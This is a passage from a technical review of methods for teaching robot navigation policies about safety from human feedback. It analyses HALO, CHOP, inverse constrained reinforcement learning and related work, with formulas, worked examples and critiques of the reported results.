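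λ = 1 + k if the annotator sees no danger

λ = −1 / (1 + k) if the annotator sees danger

An open space with all four options gets a factor λ of 5. A dangerous position gets −0.2 if all four options are available and −1 if none are. But a positive λ multiplies the score of every action in the frame by the same number, so it doesn't change their order and has no effect on the Plackett-Luce loss.

According to the appendix, training also includes a regression term, which compares the predicted rewards r̂ with target values r:

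regression loss = average of (r̂ − r)² × |r̂ − r|^γ

In this formula, γ sets how much more large errors count than small ones. If the targets are the scaled scores, as the main text suggests, this term is what lets the model learn to give dangerous pictures lower rewards overall. The term has a weight of 0.05, compared with 1 for the ranking loss. The two losses can differ in size, so the weights alone don't show how much the danger answers influenced the result.

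A negative λ can also give a worse action a higher scaled score than the corrective action. For example, if λ is −1, a corrective action with a probability of 0.40 scores −0.40, while a much worse action with a probability of 0.01 scores −0.01. Seneviratne and colleagues state that the reference action always ranks first, so their ranking presumably doesn't follow the scaled scores in such frames. However, the regression term would still pull the corrective action's reward below that of the alternatives. The paper does not explain how the software resolves this conflict.

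Another term, with a weight of 2, pushes the model to give different rewards to different actions. As printed, it also penalises a large difference in reward between two similar actions. This penalty suits open ground better than narrow hazards such as poles, where a slight difference in turn can decide whether the robot hits one.

### Linking an action to the ground ahead

To score a left turn, the reward model should use the part of the camera image that shows the ground on the left. HALO directs it to that part with a *mask*, a grid of 32 by 32 cells in which the cells on the robot's path are 1 and the others 0. To make the mask, the software calculates the path the robot would take over a fixed time and projects it onto the image, using a formula that maps points on flat ground to points in the image.

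DINOv2, an image network already trained by other researchers, divides the picture into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. A small network converts the mask into a weight between 0 and 1 for each patch, and the model multiplies the patch's description by that weight. A final network turns the weighted descriptions into a single reward. If a bin stands on the left, the mask for a left turn can give the patches that show it more weight than the mask for a right turn does.

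This may help with unseen environments, because the model can learn a relation between an action and whatever lies in its path instead of memorising whole scenes. Seneviratne and colleagues do not report a version without the mask, so how much the mask contributes is unknown. The projection assumes flat ground, so on a ramp or at the top of steps the mask would cover the wrong part of the image.

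### Three places, ten runs each

The reward model doesn't know where the robot is supposed to go. For policy training, the researchers therefore combined its output with two terms for the goal:

reward = −(distance to goal / 5 + heading error) + HALO reward / 5

If the distance is in metres, getting one metre closer to the goal counts as much as one unit of HALO reward. The policy therefore trades danger off against progress, as in ReQueST, and has no separate limit on collisions.

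The researchers trained the main policy with Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), an offline method that estimates values only for actions in the recordings, so it doesn't rely on guesses about actions nobody tried. IQL then trains the policy to copy the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that did better than expected. The researchers also used HALO with TD3-BC, another offline method, and with a conventional planner, where the learned reward replaced the obstacle cost.

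All the tests in HALO used a Husky, a wheeled robot; none of the training data came from it. A run counted as a success if the robot reached the goal without a collision.

| Method | Crosswalk with pedestrians | Pavement in low light | Corridor with glass walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALO with IQL | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| HALO with TD3-BC | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| HALO with planner | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Laser-based planner | 80% | 100% | 0% |
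| Hand-written reward with IQL | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| VANP (camera only) | 60% | 60% | not reported |

The laser-based planner did as well as HALO with IQL at the crosswalk and slightly better in low light. But it failed every run in the corridor because the laser scanner did not detect the glass walls. HALO with IQL succeeded there in eight of ten runs, a difference too large to be explained by chance. A robot with both sensors might do better than either planner, but none of the tested planners combined HALO's reward with laser-based obstacle detection.

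According to the abstract, HALO improves the success rate by at least 33.3% over the best camera-based methods. This figure matches the crosswalk comparison with VANP, where HALO with IQL succeeded in eight of ten runs and VANP in six. That is a third more successes, but a difference of only two runs, or 20 percentage points. In low light, the gap was three runs.

Two other headline figures also match comparisons with VANP at the crosswalk, but they come from different versions of HALO. HALO with IQL took a path 12.9% shorter than VANP's, with each measured relative to the human driver's path. HALO with the planner reduced the distance between the robot's path and the human's by 26.6%, but it succeeded in only seven runs and took a slightly longer path than VANP.

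*VANP* (Nazeri, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced this competing method. Its image network learned from parts of SCAND and from recordings of people walking, without labels for danger. The method differs from HALO in both design and feedback, so the comparison cannot isolate the value of the annotators' answers.

The comparison with the hand-written reward is closer, because both versions used the same learning method, IQL. The hand-written reward combined an obstacle penalty, calculated from laser data, with a penalty for jerky movement. Replacing it with HALO's learned reward raised the number of successful runs from 5 to 8, from 1 to 9 and from 0 to 8. This supports the view that human feedback can improve navigation in unseen places, although part of the gain could come from poor tuning of the hand-written reward. No experiment removed the five answers or the unsafe clips to show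 what each contributed.

The learning method also mattered a great deal. With the same HALO reward, TD3-BC succeeded in only one of ten runs at the crosswalk and one in the corridor. A reward model that ranks actions well therefore doesn't make a robot safe on its own.

### Unseen places and a new robot

Seneviratne and colleagues claim that their policies generalise to environments and hardware absent from the training data. Their abstract in the conference proceedings contains neither this claim nor the 33.3% figure. The tests support part of the claim, since the policy worked outdoors, in low light and beside glass, on a new robot and in places that were reportedly new.

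The paper doesn't state where the researchers recorded the 116 extra scenes, so it is hard to say how new the places were. It also reports no results from the training locations, so the tests cannot show whether the robot was as reliable in new places as in familiar ones. As in the PVP4Real corridor tests, the success rate does not separate collisions from failures to reach the goal.

Seneviratne and colleagues report that some versions of the model saved during training were good at outdoor scenes, while others were better at avoiding people indoors, and that the difference only became visible in testing. Rahtz and colleagues had a similar problem with their reward models. Anyone who deploys HALO would have to test the saved versions on a real robot to find out which is safe in which setting. If the HALO researchers chose a version after seeing how it did in the test places, the reported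 success rates are somewhat too high.

When the lighting changed, the robot sometimes failed to avoid obstacles in scenarios it had handled before, even in the same place. But it also managed to drive at night and among reflections and glare, so an operator couldn't predict its failures with a simple rule.

The evidence on new hardware comes from only one robot. The training data came from robots of different sizes, but the reward model receives only an image and an action, so it cannot determine whether a gap is wide enough for the robot it is controlling. A mask as wide as the robot could supply the missing width information.

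### Obstacles that leave the picture

The robot sometimes steered around an obstacle and then turned back into it once the obstacle was out of view. Seneviratne and colleagues call this object impermanence. The reward model uses one image at a time, so an obstacle that has left the image no longer affects the score.

An example with invented numbers shows how long this blind period can last. Suppose the camera sees 35 degrees to either side and the robot passes a bin 0.8 metres to its right. The bin leaves the picture while it is still 0.8/tan 35°, or about 1.1 metres, ahead of the camera. If the camera is at the front of a robot one metre long, the robot must drive more than two metres before its back is clear of the bin. If the goal lies to the right, the goal terms favour a right turn during those two metres, and the image given to the reward model shows only free ground. By the time the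 bin is visible again, it may be too late to change course, especially in a tight space.

*Less Is More* (2026) describes the same failure in LIMO, another camera-based policy. LIMO makes more use of a four-legged robot's agile movements, so it often corrects its path sideways before it has fully passed an obstacle. Models that mainly steer while moving forward rarely do this. The researchers added left and right camera views to the training data and the policy, so LIMO could keep track of obstacles beside it.

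SCAND could support a similar change for HALO, at least in part, because Spot carried five cameras around its body, though the Jackal's cameras all faced forward. Side cameras would still not help with an obstacle hidden behind something else, such as a person who has just walked behind a pillar. To account for such an obstacle, the robot would need a memory of earlier images.

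## Choosing between paths the robot did not take: CHOP

HALO turned annotators' answers into a reward model and then trained a new policy on its scores. In CHOP, from March 2026, Seneviratne and colleagues from the same group drew several possible paths on each camera image, had people compare them in pairs, and trained existing navigation models directly to predict the preferred path. Most of these paths are *counterfactual*, meaning the robot could have taken them but didn't. On average the models became safer, though one of the three collided slightly more often on a real robot, and the paper's two versions differ on what the improved models were compared with.

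### Three pretrained models

A navigation foundation model is a policy trained on driving data from many robots and places so that others can adapt it to their own robot or task. The oldest of the three in CHOP is GNM. Shah, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) trained it on more than 60 hours of driving by six kinds of robot, from a small office machine to an all-terrain vehicle. The model receives the current camera image, the five images before it and a picture of the goal, and outputs five waypoints for the robot to drive through.

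The top speeds of these robots ranged from 0.2 to 10 metres per second, so the model outputs waypoints on a common scale:

waypoint in metres = α × model output

The factor α depends on the robot's top speed. An output of 0.8 means 0.4 metres ahead for a robot with an α of 0.5, and 1.6 metres for one with an α of 2. One policy can therefore drive very different robots, but it has to infer which sort it is driving to determine whether a waypoint lies beyond an obstacle. Shah and colleagues give it recent images for this purpose. The policy flew a small drone at a fixed height, although none of its training data came from drones.

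*ViNT* (Shah, Sridhar and colleagues, 2023) has the same inputs and outputs as GNM but is larger, with 31 million parameters against GNM's 8.7 million. Its training data came from eight kinds of robot. It learned some collision avoidance from the driving it copied, although nobody had labelled dangers for it. When the researchers gave it random goal pictures of places the robot could not reach, it still explored indoor spaces and found the real goal in about 80% of runs. They had blocked off glass walls and stairwells because the robots could not handle them.

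The third model, OmniVLA, is far larger, with 7.5 billion parameters. It is a vision-language-action model, which takes images and text and outputs movements. Hirose, Glossop and colleagues (2025), in *OmniVLA*, designed it to accept a goal in several forms, including a written instruction. When another team tested the pretrained version in *Training Generalist Navigation Policies via Action Self-Distillation* (2026), a person looked at each plan of eight actions before the robot carried it out and could make the model plan again up to three times per run. That person made the same kind of judgement as CHOP's annotators, but the model did not learn from it.

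### Four paths and six comparisons

CHOP's pictures come from SCAND, the campus recordings that HALO also used. Each picture has four candidate paths. One is the path the driver took, and the software makes two more by rotating that path left and right by random angles. For the fourth, an annotator clicks where the robot should head, and the software adjusts the driver's path to end there. If the annotator decides that the robot should stop, the fourth path has zero length.

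All the moving candidates take their shape from the driver's path. If the driver went straight, no candidate curves around a bin, so the best annotators can choose is a straight path to one side of it. A robot that replans every few steps can still get round the bin in short stages, but annotators have not judged the whole manoeuvre.

Annotators then see two paths drawn on the same picture and choose the safer or more appropriate one, considering clearance from obstacles, collision risk and progress towards the goal. Four paths make six pairs to compare. In an invented example, a pedestrian is walking towards the robot, slightly to the right of centre. The driver went straight on, but the annotator asked for a stop.

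| Pair | Preferred |
|---|---|
| Driver's path, left rotation | Left rotation |
| Driver's path, right rotation | Driver's path |
| Driver's path, stop | Stop |
| Left rotation, right rotation | Left rotation |
| Left rotation, stop | Stop |
| Right rotation, stop | Stop |

Stopping wins three comparisons, the left rotation two, the driver's path one and the right rotation none, so the model learns to stop here. If the annotator had preferred the driver's path to stopping, three candidates would have tied with two wins each. The software breaks ties by choosing the annotator's suggestion first, then the driver's path, and picks at random if neither is among the tied paths. Since the annotator suggested stopping, the model would still learn to stop.

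The tally doesn't record how much better the winner was, or whether it was safe. If every moving path led into a wall, the least bad one would become the target unless the annotator had asked for a stop. The stop option is therefore very important for safety, since it lets annotators reject all the movements offered.

Eight annotators produced 1,127,520 comparisons for 187,920 pictures. There are six pictures for each second of driving in SCAND, only about 20 centimetres apart on average, so the comparisons cover far fewer distinct situations than you might expect from their number. They still took a lot of work. At two seconds each, an equal share would have kept each annotator busy for nearly 80 hours.

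The annotators judged single still images, which show where a pedestrian is but not how fast they are walking. GNM and ViNT also receive earlier images, so they have more information about movement than the annotators whose choices they are trained on. The labels are probably more reliable for desks and pillars than for people crossing the robot's path.

### Copying the winner

The next step is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a pretrained model on new data. The model predicts a path for each picture, and training reduces its distance from the preferred path:

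loss = average of ‖predicted path − preferred path‖²

CHOP applies behavioural cloning to the path that won the vote instead of the one the driver took. It discards the other three paths, whereas *CREStE* also uses rejected paths, by lowering the learned reward along them.

CHOP changes only the training targets and adds no new camera views, so the policy can still drift. The takeovers in PVP4Real supplied views of places the learner itself had reached, which CHOP's labels can't provide.

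The squared distance also causes trouble when there are two good answers. Suppose a pillar stands straight ahead. In half of the similar pictures the preferred path passes one metre to its left, and in the other half one metre to its right. If the model always predicts a path x metres to the right of the pillar's centre, its average loss is

½(x − 1)² + ½(x + 1)² = x² + 1

This is smallest at x = 0, which is a path into the pillar. Mixing "stop" and "go" labels has a milder effect, since their average is a path half as long as the "go" path. The goal's position will often resolve the conflict by favouring one side, but not when a pedestrian is directly between the robot and its goal.

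### Results on held-out recordings

Seneviratne and colleagues kept 25 of the 124 recordings they count in SCAND out of the fine-tuning and used them as a test. Holding out whole recordings is much stricter than holding out individual pictures, because neighbouring pictures are almost identical. But a held-out recording may still show a path that is also in the training data, because SCAND covers a single campus and some routes appear more than once.

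The models' pretraining data may also have included the test recordings. SCAND makes up about 9 of the 70 hours of training data listed for GNM and 5 of the 80 hours that Shah and colleagues used for ViNT. Hirose and colleagues' training code for OmniVLA also includes GNM's data. The test therefore measures performance on recordings that were not used for fine-tuning, in places that may have appeared in the pretraining data.

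The table shows how the three models changed.

| Model | Near-collisions | Distance from preferred path | Clearance from obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVLA | −63.4% | −49.8% | +9.7% |
| ViNT | −25.9% | −26.9% | +11.5% |
| GNM | −59.9% | −58.6% | +38.2% |

A near-collision is a predicted path that comes closer than the robot's width to an obstacle in the laser scan. No robot moves during this test, so the scan shows where pedestrians were when the camera took the picture, not where they would have been two seconds later. Laser scans can also miss glass, as happened with the laser-based planner in HALO's tests, so near-collisions with glass can go uncounted.

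A model could reduce its near-collisions by planning shorter paths, which tend to pass fewer obstacles. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the model's paths also moved closer to the ones annotators preferred. Annotators considered progress as well as safety, so a model that stopped everywhere would have moved away from their choices in open spaces. Still, distance from the preferred paths measures agreement with the same annotators whose preferences the model was trained on, so an improvement mainly confirms that the fine-tuning worked as intended.

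### Three indoor scenes on a new robot

The robot tests used a Vision60, a four-legged Ghost Robotics robot that doesn't appear in SCAND. In an open indoor area, a pedestrian approached and blocked the direct route. In a corridor with glass walls and pillars, people came towards the robot on either side. In a narrow passage between rows of desks, it met two people one after the other. The rest of the software only followed the waypoints and could not avoid obstacles or correct a bad path, so the outcome depended on the model.

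Each model drove five times in each scene before CHOP and five times after. The table gives the number of runs that ended within half a metre of the goal, with the average number of collisions or safety interventions per run in brackets.

| Model | Open area | Glass corridor | Between desks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNM before | 3 of 5 (0.4) | 0 of 5 (1.4) | 0 of 5 (1.8) |
| GNM with CHOP | 5 of 5 (0) | 0 of 5 (1.2) | 3 of 5 (0.4) |
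| ViNT before | 0 of 5 (1.0) | 0 of 5 (1.0) | 2 of 5 (0.8) |
| ViNT with CHOP | 0 of 5 (0) | 1 of 5 (1.8) | 2 of 5 (1.2) |
| OmniVLA before | 0 of 5 (0) | 4 of 5 (0.2) | 0 of 5 (2.0) |
| OmniVLA with CHOP | 1 of 5 (0.2) | 5 of 5 (0) | 5 of 5 (0) |

In the revised version of the paper, the models reached the goal in 9 of 45 runs (20.0%) before CHOP and 22 of 45 (48.9%) after it. The first version gave 44.4% after CHOP, and in one scene ViNT succeeded less often after CHOP than before it. The 24.4% improvement stated in that version's abstract is a difference in percentage points; the success rate more than doubled.

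Eight of the 13 additional successes came from one scene, between the desks, where OmniVLA went from no successes to five and GNM from none to three. With five runs per cell, a change of one or two successes means little, and OmniVLA's gain in this scene is the only one in the table too large to plausibly be chance on its own.

CHOP reduced collisions and interventions by 46.4% on average, but the effect varied widely between models. Over 15 runs each, OmniVLA went from 11 such events to 1 and GNM from 18 to 8, while ViNT went from 14 to 15. After CHOP, ViNT had no events in the open area but more than before in both other scenes. Its average clearance between the desks also fell, from 64 to 55 centimetres.

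In the open area, too, a robot could be safe without succeeding. OmniVLA had no collisions there before CHOP, but this result looks safe mainly because the robot covered only 24% of the route on average. ViNT with CHOP covered 89% without any events but never got within half a metre of the goal.

The annotators had never seen the test robot and almost certainly had not seen the test places, since SCAND comes from Austin and the researchers work in Maryland. People and furniture were familiar kinds of hazard. GNM and OmniVLA still had fewer collisions and interventions, which is better evidence of transfer than the held-out recordings provide. As with HALO, though, there were no robot runs in the training places for comparison. Seneviratne and colleagues also report better performance on a wheeled Husky, but give no figures.

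### Why ViNT gained so little

CHOP reports that ViNT's predicted paths varied widely in quality after fine-tuning. Some avoided people, while others appeared to steer into them. The paper suggests that this may explain the inconsistent robot results. The revised version attributes the smaller gains to differences in the models' underlying capabilities and in how they respond to fine-tuning, which describes the problem more than it explains it.

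One possible cause is the strength of the fine-tuning. When Shah and colleagues adapted ViNT to a driving simulator, they made 5 passes through the new data with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 0.0001. CHOP's fine-tuning used 30 passes and a rate of 0.0005, according to the first version of the paper. Shah and colleagues had used those settings to train ViNT from scratch, and such heavy training on one campus could overwrite some of what the model had learned elsewhere. OmniVLA had more protection, because its fine-tuning left the original network unchanged and trained only small additions that make up about 3% of its parameters. But GNM received even heavier training than ViNT and improved a lot, so heavy fine-tuning can't be the full explanation.

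In a more informative comparison in the revised paper, Seneviratne and colleagues also used the labels to train a reward model, much as in HALO, and then adjusted each policy towards paths with high predicted rewards. The reward model learns from two paths at a time, using the same formula that HALO applies to 25 actions. On held-out recordings, it picked the path people had preferred in 83% of comparisons. With this method, ViNT had no collisions or interventions in any of its 15 runs, though it still reached the goal in only 4. The labels therefore contained enough information to make ViNT much safer, but training it to copy the preferred path had not made use of that information.

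The averaging problem may explain this, although no experiment tests that explanation directly. A reward model can give high scores to passing a pillar on either side and a low score to driving into it, so a policy that maximises the score has no incentive to average the two routes. The reward model also learns from the losing paths, which copying ignores. CHOP itself makes this second point, noting that keeping all the comparisons preserves information that is lost when only the winner is kept.

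Some of the paper's figures for the reward-based version are wrong. For OmniVLA in the open area, the paper reports that 40% of runs reached the goal but that the robot covered only 20% of the route on average. Two complete runs out of five would alone bring that average to about 40%. For GNM in the glass corridor, it reports 1.10 events per run, which would be five and a half events in five runs. These errors don't affect the ViNT result, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences between the two versions of CHOP.

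### The missing control

To show that human preferences made the models safer, the researchers need to rule out the effect of the extra training. Fine-tuning on SCAND gives a model more practice at driving among pedestrians at walking pace, whatever targets it learns from. This matters for ViNT and GNM, whose earlier training included off-road vehicles and, in ViNT's case, cars. The right control is a copy of each model fine-tuned the same way on the same pictures, but with the drivers' recorded paths as targets. Any remaining difference between the two versions would be due to the preferences.

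The first version of the paper compares CHOP with the pretrained models, so it does not separate the two effects. The revised version states that its baselines are the control just described, models fine-tuned on the recorded paths. Yet the baseline figures are the same in both versions, in the recorded scenes and on the robot. Several main results are also unchanged, including the 49.7% average drop in near-collisions and the 19.8% increase in clearance.

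The two descriptions can't both be right. Fine-tuning would have changed the models' predictions for thousands of test images, and new robot runs would hardly have produced identical results in all nine combinations of model and scene. Perhaps the baselines had this fine-tuning from the start and the first version described them wrongly. If the revised version is wrong instead, there was no such control. As the paper stands, the improvement could come partly from additional training.

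The doubt applies more to the results on recorded scenes than to the robot tests, since training on SCAND should help most with images from SCAND. It doesn't affect the comparison between copying the winning path and learning a reward, because both methods start from the same labels.

### Learning to stop and wait

In the first version of the paper, Seneviratne and colleagues report that models trained with CHOP learned to stop and wait for people to pass. This is the best evidence that the preferences changed the models' behaviour. The drivers in SCAND rarely stopped and waited, but annotators often chose that option. More training on the drivers' paths would mostly have taught the models to keep moving, so the stopping probably came from the annotators' choices.

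In a held-out recording of a hallway with two pedestrians, one walking with the robot and one towards it, models with CHOP left more room to the side and sometimes paused. In another, on a crowded outdoor walkway next to a construction barrier, OmniVLA and GNM with CHOP moved aside earlier and occasionally slowed or stopped while people went by. The baseline models planned paths directly into pedestrians. ViNT was again the exception, as it planned paths into people both before and after CHOP.

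These descriptions cover selected scenes, and a shortened path can have more than one cause. A model trained on a mixture of "stop" and "go" labels may slow down because it is averaging them, rather than because it has learned to wait. One could check this by counting how often each model stops when someone is in its way and how often it stops in an empty hallway. A model that has learned to wait should stop often when someone is in its way, start again once the person has gone, and almost never stop in an empty hallway.

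Stopping is attractive in an unseen environment because the robot doesn't need to know a way around the people and furniture in front of it. It does need to recognise that something is in its way, and training on SCAND may not have prepared it to do so for a glass door or the top of a staircase. It also needs to know when to move again, or it can get stuck, as FlowPilot tends to in crowds. A robot that stops halfway over a crossing may be waiting in the most dangerous place.

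The revised version of the paper mentions neither the stop option nor the waiting behaviour. Researchers could test the link between them directly by fine-tuning the same models twice, once with all the labels and once without the pictures in which annotators chose stopping. If only the models trained with all the labels waited for pedestrians, the waiting would have to come from the annotators' choices, whichever baseline the researchers used.

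## Keeping the constraint separate from the policy: inference from demonstrations and rules in words

CHOP trains people's judgements about danger into the same network that steers the robot. An operator can't extract the preference for waiting from that network and give it to another robot, or adjust it when the robot moves from a campus to a hospital. Other researchers keep the safety constraint in a separate component. Some infer it from demonstrations, or from labels of safe and unsafe behaviour, and then train new agents under it. Others let people state a rule in words while the robot is running. A separate constraint is easier to transfer to an unseen environment, but it works there only if the robot can recognise what it applies to.

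### What a detour reveals

If a skilled driver passes up the quickest route, something on that route is probably off limits. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) built a learning method on this idea in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. It inverts the constrained decision problem, so the algorithm is given the reward and the demonstrations and has to infer the constraints. In their example, a simulator has two bridges, and the lower one is the quickest way to the goal. In the real world, a lion sits on that bridge. An agent trained only in the simulator would cross there and get eaten, but an agent that has seen experts take the longer way can conclude that it should avoid the lower bridge, even without knowing about the lion.

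The method assumes that demonstrators usually choose routes with a high reward, though with some randomness, and never use a forbidden one. The probability that they take a route τ is then

P(τ) = exp(β r(τ)) ζ(τ) / Z

Here r(τ) is the total reward of route τ, and β sets how reliably people pick the best route. The permission function ζ(τ) is 1 if every step of the route is allowed and 0 otherwise. Z is the sum of exp(β r) ζ over all possible routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm looks for the ζ that makes the recorded demonstrations most probable.

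Suppose a robot has to cross a lobby laid out as a grid of three rows and five columns. It starts at the left end of the middle row and must reach the right end of that row. It can change rows only in the first and last columns, so going straight takes four moves and using the top or bottom row takes six. Each move has a reward of −1, and β is 1. The floor in the centre of the lobby is wet, and five demonstrators all go round it.

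If nothing were forbidden, each demonstrator would go straight with probability e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + 2e⁻⁶), or 0.79. The chance that all five would take a detour is 0.21⁵, about 1 in 2,300. If ζ forbids the wet cell, that chance is 1. The five detours are therefore strong evidence that something in the middle row is forbidden.

The same formula shows that demonstrations can reveal a hazard only if it blocks a route people would otherwise have wanted to take. Suppose a side room contains a second wet patch, and the only route through it takes 14 moves. Even if nothing were forbidden, people would take that route about once in 28,000 trips, so its absence from the demonstrations is almost no evidence that the patch is forbidden.

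### Training the policy and the permission function in turn

A real robot has too many possible routes to list, so Anwar and colleagues use a neural network for ζ. The network gives each step a value between 0 and 1, and they multiply these values along the route. Training alternates between two stages.

In the first stage, a policy learns to earn as much reward as possible in a simulator while keeping its expected cost, 1 − ζ, below a very small limit. This stage uses the Lagrangian method. In the second stage, the algorithm compares the policy's routes with the demonstrations and adjusts ζ in the direction

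average of ∇ log ζ over the demonstrations − average of ∇ log ζ over the policy's routes

where ∇ log ζ is the change in the network's parameters that would raise the permission for a route. The first term raises ζ where the demonstrators went, and the second lowers it where the policy went. In the lobby, the first policy would drive straight through the middle, so ζ would fall there. The next policy would go round, its routes would match the demonstrations, and the two terms would cancel out.

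An extra term pushes ζ towards 1 everywhere, so that the network forbids as little as possible. This is a reasonable way to avoid overfitting, but the network then tends to allow anything the data don't rule out. For a robot in a new place, allowing these cases by default is more dangerous than forbidding them.

Retraining the policy after every adjustment to ζ would be slow, so the algorithm adjusts ζ several times for each policy. It reweights the policy's old routes to account for the changes and stops adjusting when those routes become too unrepresentative. The policy breaks the unknown constraint many times before ζ improves, so the method needs a simulator. Anwar and colleagues suggest learning from recorded data alone as future work.

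### The same constraint in another body

The main test used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that earns reward by moving away from its starting point. Moving backwards is easier for it than moving forwards, so the researchers forbade every position with x below −3 and gave the learner demonstrations from an expert agent that respected this limit. The method learned to match the expert, as did a baseline that Anwar and colleagues adapted from a well-known imitation method.

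The two methods differed once the researchers gave their constraints to other agents. One was a Point robot with a different reward, for circling the origin at a distance of 10 units. The other was an Ant with two legs disabled. Only the agents trained under the new method's constraint reached expert level. Agents trained under the rival's constraint, or under one from a plain classifier, committed no violations but earned less than an agent that ignored the constraint. Anwar and colleagues take this as a sign that both constraints forbade too much. The rival's constraint had not held back the original Ant, but the classifier had already performed much worse in the original experiments.

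This is good evidence that a constraint can transfer to a different robot and a different task. It is not evidence about new visual scenes, because no agent used a camera and the forbidden region stayed in the same place. To make the constraint work for the Point robot, the researchers trained ζ on the x and y coordinates alone, so it could only learn a boundary in position. They left out the Ant's other measurements because those describe a body that the Point robot doesn't have.

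### When the wet patch moves

In the lobby, a constraint stored as coordinates would forbid the third cell of the middle row. If the centre dried and a cleaner mopped the top row the next day, the robot would still avoid the centre. It might well drive across the wet top row, because the top and bottom rows are equally long. In another building, the coordinates would be meaningless. A constraint stored as "wet floor" would cover all these cases, provided the robot can recognise wet floor through its camera.

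The demonstrations don't show which of the two the robot should learn. Since the robot can change rows only at the ends, forbidding the second, third or fourth cell of the middle row would explain the detours equally well. So would forbidding "dark floor", if water darkens the tiles, or "the spot under the lamp". Preferring the rule that forbids the least doesn't help, because each of these rules forbids just one cell in this lobby. They would lead to different behaviour only in the next building, where the lamp may hang over dry carpet.

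More demonstrations in the same lobby would not break the tie, but recordings from several buildings could, as long as the water, the lamps and the dark tiles appear in different combinations. The racing car that Kazantzidis and colleagues trained probably had this problem, since it seems to have learned a rule about colours.

### Dividing the reward from the constraint

The ambiguity gets worse if nobody supplies the reward. The five people in the lobby may have avoided the wet floor, or they may just like walking beside walls. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, point out that many pairs of reward and constraint lead to the same best behaviour. If the learned constraint includes part of the task, such as a preference for heading towards one particular door, it will hinder the robot when it has to go somewhere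 else.

Their method, TCL, first infers a single overall reward r that explains the demonstrations and then splits it:

r = r_task + r_constraint

A designer chooses the features that the task reward may use, such as the distance to the goal. Using only these features, the algorithm searches for the task reward whose policy behaves most like the demonstrators, and it attributes the remaining differences in behaviour to the constraint. In a new scenario, the designer supplies a new task reward, and a new policy trains under the old constraint. No step's constraint value may exceed the highest value in the demonstrations.

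In the largest test, a simulated tray had to carry an object to a goal without letting it tilt more than 15 degrees. The learner received 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object. Jang and colleagues then generated 6,000 test environments with three types of object and randomized the starting and goal positions in half of them. TCL succeeded in up to 89.1% of tests. Its largest lead over the next best method, from Anwar and colleagues, was 72%, on objects absent from the demonstrations. The older method's success rate dropped sharply with new objects, and Jang and colleagues attribute this to its constraint still including parts of the task.

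In a test closer to navigation, a point had to reach a goal while staying between 0.1 and 0.15 units from a curved wall. TCL broke the constraint less often than any of the five comparison methods on 100 new, randomly generated walls. The new layouts do test transfer, but the agent received its distance from the wall as a number, and a constraint on that number applies to a new wall unchanged. The equivalent in the lobby would be a sensor that gives the robot its distance from the nearest water.

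The method therefore helps separate the task from the constraint, but it can't distinguish "wet floor" from "dark floor" if both fit the data. A trained program supplied the simulated demonstrations, so the tests also leave out the inconsistencies of human driving. The robot also needs practice to learn a new policy for each new scenario. When Jang and colleagues transferred the tray constraint to a real robot arm, each algorithm trained on the arm for two hours. A motorised mechanism put the object back whenever it fell, but a delivery robot practising on an unfamiliar street would have no such mechanism.

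### One label for a whole trajectory

Demonstrations require someone who can do the task. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024), the learner instead generates its own behaviour, and an evaluator watches recordings of it between rounds of training. The evaluator marks a recording as unsafe if anything unsafe happened in it. This is less work than marking every step, but the learner has to infer which step was unsafe.

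If each step is safe with probability p(s, a), then the whole recording is safe with probability

P(safe) = Π p(sₜ, aₜ)

This product becomes tiny for long recordings. Even if the network gives each step a 99% chance of being safe, a recording of 500 steps gets a probability of about 0.7%. Chirra and colleagues found that training on this formula was unstable. They therefore give every step the label of its whole recording and train an ordinary classifier on the steps. With enough data, its estimate for a step approaches

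p(s, a) = n_safe / (n_safe + n_unsafe)

where n_safe and n_unsafe count how often the step occurs in recordings with each label. The step gets a cost of 1 if this estimate is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

In an invented example, a robot sometimes falls down stairs at the end of a hallway. The fall never occurs in a safe recording, so its estimate is 0 and it gets a cost of 1. The hallway appears in 20 safe recordings and 30 unsafe ones, so its estimate is 0.4 and it also gets a cost of 1, although it is harmless. The errors all overestimate the cost, and Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy within the limit on the learned cost is also within the limit on the true cost.

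The proof assumes that the labels are correct and that they cover every state. In an unseen environment, the second assumption fails unless the classifier treats the new situations as similar to ones already labeled. Even during training, some of the classifier's mistakes go uncorrected. If it wrongly treats a hallway as unsafe, the policy avoids the hallway, and no safe recordings of it can accumulate. The evaluator does see what happens when the classifier wrongly treats a place as safe, because the policy goes there.

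To save the evaluator's time, the software shows only recordings that contain enough states unlike those already labelled. In the experiments, however, a script gave all the labels. In one task, a Point robot had to circle inside two boundaries, and one label per 500-step recording was enough. After about 890 recordings had been labelled, the robot was out of bounds in 1.9% of steps, compared with 0.4% in the best run of an algorithm that knew the true cost.

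Obstacles were harder because a robot touches a small obstacle for only a few steps out of a thousand, so a single label for the whole recording gives the classifier very little information. In the tasks with obstacles, and in the simulated driving, the script therefore labelled every step. The Point robot's obstacle course needed nearly 7,900 recordings of 1,000 steps each, or about 7.9 million labels, which is more than a person could supply. Labels on whole recordings have worked for fixed boundaries and speed limits, but not yet for the collisions that matter most in navigation.

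Chirra and colleagues also moved the learned costs from the Point robot to Doggo, a simulated robot that is harder to control. They had given the classifier only distance readings to obstacles and boundaries, leaving out measurements of the robot's own body. On the obstacle course, Doggo's average cost was 37.3 with the learned cost function and 40.9 with the true one, against a limit of 40. Its average reward was lower with the learned function, at 1.20 instead of 1.45. Each average comes from three training runs. As with the Ant, the new body faced the same kind of hazard as before, and the agent had no camera.

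### Written rules in a grid

A constraint inferred before deployment is already fixed when the robot arrives in a new place, but a written rule can be changed there. Many navigation models, including OmniVLA, one of the models in CHOP, accept written instructions, but these usually set the goal. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, studied rules that specify only what to avoid and leave the agent to work out the task itself.

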